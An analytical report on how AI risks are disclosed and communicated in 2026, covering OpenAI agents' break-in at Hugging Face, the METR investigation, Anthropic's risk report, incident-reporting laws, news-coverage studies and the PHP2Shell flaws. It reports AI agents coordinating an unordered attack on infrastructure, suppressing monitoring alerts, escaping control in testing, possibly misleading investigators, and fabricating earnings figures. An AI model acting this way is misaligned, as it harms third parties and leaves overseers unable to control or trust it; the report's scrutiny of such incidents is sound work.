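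Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download, advised companies in its first disclosure to keep such a model ready for emergencies. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked requests to help analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The advice may well be sound, but it also suits Hugging Face's business, just as the offer of access suited OpenAI's.

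### A warning shot or a foreseeable failure

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. But California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. When he announced the suit, Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed a culture that puts growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls the idea of rogue machines convenient for the company because it lets OpenAI avoid blame while making its models look extremely powerful.

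Each description gives the public something different to worry about. If the main problem is what AI can now do, every company faces it and the public needs new defences, but if the problem is negligence, existing law can deal with it by punishing the company. OpenAI's own findings support much of Bonta's case. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it later found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

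A company can be responsible for an accident that also reveals a new danger. METR's evidence that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack nobody had ordered is important regardless of who was careless, and other companies' models will soon have similar abilities. "Warning shot" is a poor phrase for such an accident because it leaves out who was responsible.

The suit is based on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to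 reports OpenAI had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Officials' statements also need checking. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model.

Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret for the same reason as the tonnage of chemicals in Charles Elkins's invented newspaper story. Readers would need to know how serious each case was and how many tests OpenAI had run. Eighty failures in a thousand runs would be 8 per cent, while 80 in ten million would be fewer than one in 100,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands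 of agents for the July tests alone. Bonta complains that the company has refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about, and has mostly sent his office public material and redacted messages.

The lawsuit also gives other companies a reason to keep quiet. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own announcement in October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Union Carbide's lawyers feared in 1985 that a company's statements would be used against it this way. Although Bonta thinks OpenAI published too little, a careful lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it published too much. Courts and legislators could weaken the incentive to keep quiet by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

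### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

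Besides correcting the point about motive, the investigators reported that the agents had been instructed to solve each task only in the intended way. This partly filled a gap that Forlini had noticed, since OpenAI's report left out the instructions. OpenAI at first gave the investigators about 285 records, selected because they contained signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. They then traced 100 random messages and estimated that the fuller set included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity.

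However, they had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The investigators answered seven questions, including one OpenAI had added, about the period from 26 June to 13 July. They did not examine whether the company's safeguards were adequate, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also did not check OpenAI's technical report, which they hadn't seen before it was published. Because the two reports came out on the same day, readers could easily assume that the investigators had verified OpenAI's.

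Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a truly independent inquiry impossible, and compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is too harsh, since the investigators had over a thousand unredacted records, but the narrow scope is a weakness. David Krueger of the University of Montreal made the more lasting criticism that groups like METR can study such incidents only if companies let them in, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies they judge.

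Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission illustrates Covello's advice to disclose weaknesses, and it means readers should not treat METR as fully independent. METR has separately asked for deeper access in future investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants to search training data for similar incidents and have companies retrain models without parts of the data to see which parts caused the behaviour.

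### Anthropic's risk report

A company can report a past incident from records, but to report on harm that hasn't happened yet, it has to make a judgement about the future. In its risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, was low as of July 2026. In October, METR assessed this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

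METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

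METR in effect gave a low estimate and said that the knowledge behind it was weak, much as risk analysts recommend. An Anthropic executive who told a legislator only that METR agreed the risk was low would repeat the British ministers' mistake over BSE. The reason for the estimate matters too, because it may stop applying. If the risk is low because a model lacks certain abilities, the next model may have them, and the risk could then rise even if the company's safeguards are just as good as before.

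Outside review was especially valuable here because METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Some of them led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured, even if every sentence in it was true.

Suppose a company tests its monitoring 20 times and it catches the misbehaviour in 12 tests. The company publishes ten of the tests, including nine successes, and withholds the rest for security reasons. Readers see a success rate of 90 per cent, when the real rate is 60 per cent. The company may have had an honest reason for withholding each test, but readers can't tell.

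A reviewer who has seen the unredacted material can't reveal what was removed, but can tell readers whether it would make them more or less worried. METR did this for Anthropic's report. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators could still say that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to their conclusions. A short statement of this kind from the reviewer should accompany every redacted report.

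Companies have good reasons to be cautious about what they disclose. Details of a security flaw help attackers until somebody fixes it, and a full description of how a company monitors its agents could help people, or future models, avoid detection. OpenAI gave intellectual property as its reason for several of the redactions. Early findings may also be wrong, as the July account of the agents' motive was. But security reasons often no longer apply once the flaws are fixed. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its systems and published a technical account, including code, about two weeks after its first announcement.

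### Who reads these documents

Even a candid report informs only the people who read it. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators wrote about 150 pages on the break-in, much of which only specialists can understand. Most participants in the focus groups that Engagious ran in August had not heard of the incident.

OpenAI says that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside the companies can examine for themselves, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. If a company writes mainly for specialists, they can find mistakes, and journalists and regulators can pass on the main points, but most people can't examine a long technical report. Many also distrust AI developers already, so they have little reason to accept a company's summary of one.

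Hugging Face's first announcement suggests what a public version should contain, although parts of it are technical too. Readers need to know what happened, whether it affects them, what they should do, what the company hasn't found out and when it will report again. Such a notice would fit on one page. OpenAI's August summary describes the agents' activities at length before telling customers that the incident did not affect their data.

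Covello's partnership rule would require more than a readable notice. No company uses these documents to ask the public whether it should run such tests, or how much risk to other people's computers would be acceptable. Hugging Face's users faced a risk from an experiment they did not know about.

### What companies have to disclose

When the wiki episode came to light, no American law required OpenAI to tell the public about it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

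California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether July's events met that standard. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting similar incidents but does not take effect until January 2027.

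| Rule | What it asks for | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office | 15 days, or two for the most severe | Law |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of similar incidents to the state | 72 hours | Law from January 2027 |
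| OpenAI's framework | Public reports of cases that its staff select | 6 or 12 working days, with no deadline for complex cases | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

The EU deadlines are the ones Nolan gives. The Act itself only requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", and the numbers of days come from a voluntary code of practice.

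These incident reports go to officials, who don't have to publish them. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress. That would be a strong argument for mandatory reporting if true, because the company would have been more open where the law required it.

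SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not require them to let an outside group such as METR check the assessment.

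OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* goes further than the laws in one respect, by promising public reports on incidents that hurt nobody. Any employee can propose a case. OpenAI had conceded that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc and that it often waited until it had several incidents to report together. One of the first six reports describes a model that made up earnings figures and attributed them to the source the user had asked for.

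The framework's weakness is its deadlines. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 working days and those needing slightly more investigation within 12. It sets no timetable for complex cases, including those that may require notifying another organisation. The Hugging Face break-in would have been one of these, so the framework is least definite about the most important incidents. A better rule would require a short notice within days and a full report later, which is roughly what OpenAI did in July without a framework.

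The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Regular audits could cover what METR did not in its six days at OpenAI, such as whether safeguards work before anything goes wrong. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace it, so the auditors will face the pressure that METR described in its footnote. The public will benefit directly only if the auditors can publish their findings and say whether anything the company withheld would have changed them.

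## News coverage of AI risks

Few people will read an auditor's findings or a company's technical report, so most of what the public knows about AI's dangers comes from journalists. Covello thinks the media are very important in setting agendas but generally prefer politics to risk, simplicity to complexity, and stories about wrongdoing, blame and danger to stories about safety.

Sandman had given officials a more precise version in 1986. According to *Explaining Environmental Risk to the Media*, a summary by the natural resources foundation RNRF, he told them that reporters first want to know whether a situation is risky. They then move on to what caused it, who is responsible and what it will cost, and seldom cover how large the risk is. The National Research Council was more cautious, and counted stereotypes about how journalists react to risk messages among the misconceptions in the field.

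### What researchers found when they counted

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles that mentioned AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that reported a negative impact of AI and sort the impacts into categories. Two of the researchers had first sorted 1,060 impacts by hand so they could check the model's work.

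Only 16,312 of the articles, or 38 per cent, reported a negative impact. Some of the others barely discussed AI, but even among the 32,439 that reported a positive or negative impact, only about half reported a negative one. That share would probably have been higher if journalists cared mainly about danger.

About half of the 16,312 articles covered risks classed as societal, chiefly lost jobs and political deception. A third covered legal risks and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental ones in 1.9 per cent. Extinction therefore did not dominate the news in this period, as some critics of the 2023 warnings had feared it would. News outlets also paid almost no attention to the harms that did best in the British trial of messages about AI.

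These figures are rough. GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of the test impacts into a plainly wrong category, and the researchers dropped half of their 12 categories because the model handled them badly.

The same team compared six countries more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). This time they used the seven risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks, and GPT-4o's sorting matched theirs much more often. They found 12,385 articles that reported negative impacts. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered each of three categories. An article could cover more than one.

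| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| Britain | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

The differences between American outlets were just as large. Malicious use appeared in 43.1 per cent of the articles from right-wing outlets, and social, economic and environmental harm in 25.7 per cent. Right-wing outlets also covered discrimination in more of their articles than left-wing ones did (36.1 per cent against 24.9 per cent), but the two groups were often writing about different things. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour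 and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

This is good evidence for Covello's view that politics matters to journalists, since it affects which risks they cover and whom they blame. However, the evidence includes only about 460 right-wing articles. Neither study measured how well the articles explained a risk, so they can't be used to test the claim about simplicity. The two collections probably overlap a lot, because the team used the same news database and dates for both. They also leave out most paywalled articles, which include some of the more detailed reporting.

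Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked whether reporters are especially negative about AI or negative about everything. They compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and used two AI models to identify each article's tone and moral. They estimated that a North American article had a 33 per cent chance of being negative if it was about AI and 41 per cent if it was not. In the other regions, an article about AI had a 13 to 15 per cent chance of being negative. North American journalists do dwell on bad news, as Covello says, but they were somewhat less negative about AI than about other subjects.

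North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for those articles' more negative tone. This adjustment may remove too much, because a reporter who discovers a real danger will write a negative article about it. All three collections end in the autumn of 2024, so they include no coverage from after AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers.

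Many specialists have the opposite complaint, that reporters believe too much of what AI companies tell them. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry sources tend to lead the reporting and that journalists often take their claims at face value. AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* lists recurring faults from more than 50 articles, including repeating press statements and leaving out limitations. The articles aren't a representative sample, so the list can't show how common the faults are. But if Nielsen is right, AI companies will often meet trusting reporters, and Covello's advice prepares spokespeople for suspicious ones.

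### The PHP leak

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites. In August 2026 researchers found two flaws in it, both many years old, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that exploiting the flaws took steps so complicated that people could barely have managed it, and that AI models made it much easier.

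The finders told PHP's developers privately, which is normal practice. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that this "coordinated disclosure" gives the developers time to write a fix and gives companies that distribute or protect the software advance notice under embargo. Everyone else learns the details when the fix is ready, although no law enforces the embargo.

This one failed in several places. On 20 October someone posted the flaws' identification numbers on a public forum. The post gave too high a severity score and no technical details. Within hours, PHP's team responded with a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact* (2026). It gave the corrected score and the exact release time, told users to prepare, and promised full details with the fix. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's account, the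 team had also brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour after the notice, Calif, one of the companies that had found the flaws, accidentally published a video of its attack working. Another company released the fix more than six hours early.

The notice is a good model of partial disclosure. Covello's advice to disclose early and share more when in doubt works for arsenic, because a smelter's fumes don't become more dangerous when an agency publishes a warning. But a warning about a software flaw also reaches people who want to exploit the flaw. PHP's team told people at once that there was a danger and what to do, held back only the details that would help an attacker, and gave a date for publishing them.

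Even the fix helped attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Richter (2026) reports in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* that Cloudflare, which protects websites, counted thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes. On the most cautious reading, the rate rose from about 1,000 an hour to more than 13,000. Hackaday adds that AI tools have cut the time between the publication of a flaw's details and a working attack to hours.

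Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* argues that companies should protect their customers first and publish later. It defends the company that confirmed the leak without giving details, and criticises a researcher who published a working attack before the fix was out. The argument is sound, although Akamai sells such protection and benefits from early access.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Amazon recorded an attempt to use one of the flaws on 17 October, three days before the public leak, so at least one probable attacker knew about them when most website owners did not. Wiz and Calif had both used AI in their searches, and a criminal with similar tools might find the same flaw during an embargo. Embargoes also favour large companies. When researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, a few companies got early notice and then advertised that they were already safe, while others were unprepared.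 A short embargo with a fixed end date seems the best compromise, and it should be shorter now that AI can help criminals find flaws.

#### Attempts and break-ins

Many organisations, including the Port of Rotterdam and Japan's finance ministry, took their websites offline as a precaution, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026). Australia's cyber security agency also took down the site that carried its advice.

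Some headlines went beyond the evidence. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* explains further down that its counts of exposed servers are not counts of confirmed break-ins. The headline of TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* refers to big websites that "say they were targeted", but the article describes sites that shut down to avoid becoming targets. An attempt can also be harmless. About a third of the 250,000 requests Fastly examined came from tools that identified themselves as defensive, although an attacker could use the same label.

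Other reports were more balanced. Kommersant's review of the foreign press, *«Мегауязвимость угрожает интернету»*, reports that the German tabloid Bild warned of a threat to the internet, while the Times of India stressed that most of the sites had gone offline deliberately. The New York Times included the view of a small-business supplier, who found it hopeful that AI, which people expect to kill everyone, had discovered the problem.

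Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted break-ins but only a handful of confirmed ones, and some experts thought the threat had been overblown. That judgement may have been premature. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an attacker who used one of the flaws to get into a network linked to the US government and then tried passwords on every account. The flaws could also leak passwords from a server's memory without leaving much trace. Warnings that work often look exaggerated afterwards, and nobody can tell how many break-ins the shutdowns and hurried repairs prevented.

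A correction by Unit 42, the research arm of a security company, probably got less attention than it deserved. Unit 42 had linked an attack on a European government body to the PHP flaws. Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026) reports that Unit 42 withdrew the claim on 25 October because it could not confirm that the attacker had got in that way.

### The outages of November

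Less than a month later, seven large organisations had serious computer failures within a week. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a version of an Associated Press report, gives the dates and explanations.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office tools | A hidden defect in a network fix first deployed in the summer |
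| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications, which grounded flights for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures | A system outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins to its website and app | A technical issue |
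| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its own failure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, explained more about the NSA's outage, telling Fox News that some systems had not come back up after staff patched the PHP flaws. AI had therefore contributed indirectly to that outage, because researchers had used it to find the flaws the agency was hurrying to fix.

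Reporters had to explain this link without implying that AI had broken the systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) does this in its text by separating the confirmed causes from the general worry about AI. The title of The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* presupposes that AI was driving the outages, which nobody had shown. The article also quotes the Washington Sun's report that, according to experts, most of the failures came from attempts to fix flaws found by AI. An official gave such an explanation only for the NSA's failure. Microsoft did not say what its fix was for, but it began deploying the fix months before the PHP flaws became public, so the PHP repairs can't have been the reason for it.

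Senator Josh Hawley doubted the official account, telling reporters that if this was all a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world. Whether he was right depends on how often such failures happen, which the coverage did not report. To illustrate with invented rates, if 100 failures of this size occurred at random each year, or about 1.9 a week, the chance of seven or more in a given week would be about 0.4 per cent, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 17 per cent. With only 50 failures a year, the yearly chance would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Reporters also look harder for outages when they are already covering them, and in a quieter week few would have noticed that Marriott's customers couldn't sign in.

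People reacted before anyone had worked this out. According to The Week's summary, Bloomberg described some Americans panic-buying food, water and batteries. A political video maker told the Associated Press that the failures gave people a sense of helplessness, which is close to lack of control, one of Sandman's outrage factors.

The official message also became harder to defend when the Associated Press later reported, citing an anonymous source, that someone had breached an unclassified CIA computer system. The earlier statements were about the outages, so the report did not contradict them, but a reader who remembered only "no cyberattack" could easily have thought it did.

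### Prepared messages

Covello's advice to prepare a few positive messages and repeat them helps a reporter who has half an hour to file. A short, consistent statement is easy to quote accurately, and it is less likely to need correcting if the spokesperson has checked it beforehand. The advice also discourages speculation, which would have left the public with seven theories about the cause in November if seven organisations had each offered one.

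Problems start when a reporter asks a question that the message doesn't answer. "There is no evidence of a cyberattack" could mean that investigators searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that they had barely begun. A spokesperson who only repeats the sentence when asked which is true sounds as though they are hiding something. After the November outages, the Associated Press asked the companies for more details and none gave any, which left room for other people's theories. The NSA's phrase "scheduled routine maintenance" may have been accurate, since staff can schedule urgent repairs, but after Clayton's interview it looked like an attempt to avoid mentioning the PHP flaws.

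Sandman (1994), in *Mass Media and Environmental Risk*, warned that everyone suffers when spokespersons are inept. Much of the problem here is the word "positive". Prepared messages would be better if they included the most important thing the organisation doesn't know, what it has checked so far and when it will speak again. The NSA could have said that a repair prompted by the PHP flaws had stopped a network from restarting, that staff had found no sign of an intruder but were still checking, and that it would report again the next day. This statement would take no longer to quote, and repeating it would not seem evasive because it admits what the agency doesn't know. A secret agency may have reasons to say less, but Clayton still explained the outage on television.

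Repetition is more dangerous when the reporter is trusting. If an AI company repeats three reassuring sentences and the reporter prints them unchecked, the company in effect gets an advertisement. The media rule doesn't prevent this, so reporters have to check the claims themselves.

### Advice for reporters

The best-known guidance is a chapter on AI that the Associated Press added in August 2023 to its Stylebook, a manual that many newsrooms use. The Reuters Institute (2023) interviewed Garance Burke, the investigative reporter who led the work. She wants journalists to get past the argument over whether AI is good or bad and ask basic questions, such as how a system works, how well it performs, who profits from it and whom it might harm. She also wants them to talk to auditors, academics, regulators and former employees as well as the developer. Asking these questions would prevent much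 of the credulous reporting that Nielsen describes.

Burke told reporters to distrust developers who call their tools breakthroughs, because few tools are. That advice was reasonable in 2023, but a reporter who dismissed Wiz's claims about AI as marketing in October 2026 would have missed the main point of the story. It is safer to ask for evidence and report what it shows, even when it supports the company.

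Aspen Digital (2026), a programme of the Aspen Institute, published a more detailed rubric with the Online News Association. Under the rubric, writers should name the kind of AI system involved, state its limits, correct false claims, look for sources outside the industry and make clear which people made the decisions. They should also avoid verbs such as "believes" that suggest a mind. The sentence "AI found the PHP flaws" is poor by this standard because it leaves out the human role. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that a person had decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

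The advice to avoid human-like verbs when describing AI may matter less than its popularity suggests. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans several pages about chatbots or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like language. The wording made little or no difference to their views on subjects such as losing control of AI or the value of safety tests. Another 97 people read published articles about AI's severe dangers, and their views changed substantially. A study of a single sitting can't rule out a gradual effect from years of human-like language. Still, news editors should probably give checking an article's claims priority over checking its verbs.

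The rule about human decisions is also harder to follow now that AI agents sometimes do things nobody ordered, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A reporter has to describe both what the agents did and who ran them without proper safeguards. The rubric also doesn't cover the problems that caused the most trouble in October and November. Reporters would benefit from a few more rules, such as distinguishing attempted attacks from successful ones, giving the usual rate when they report a cluster, and leaving out the details of a flaw until people can fix it.
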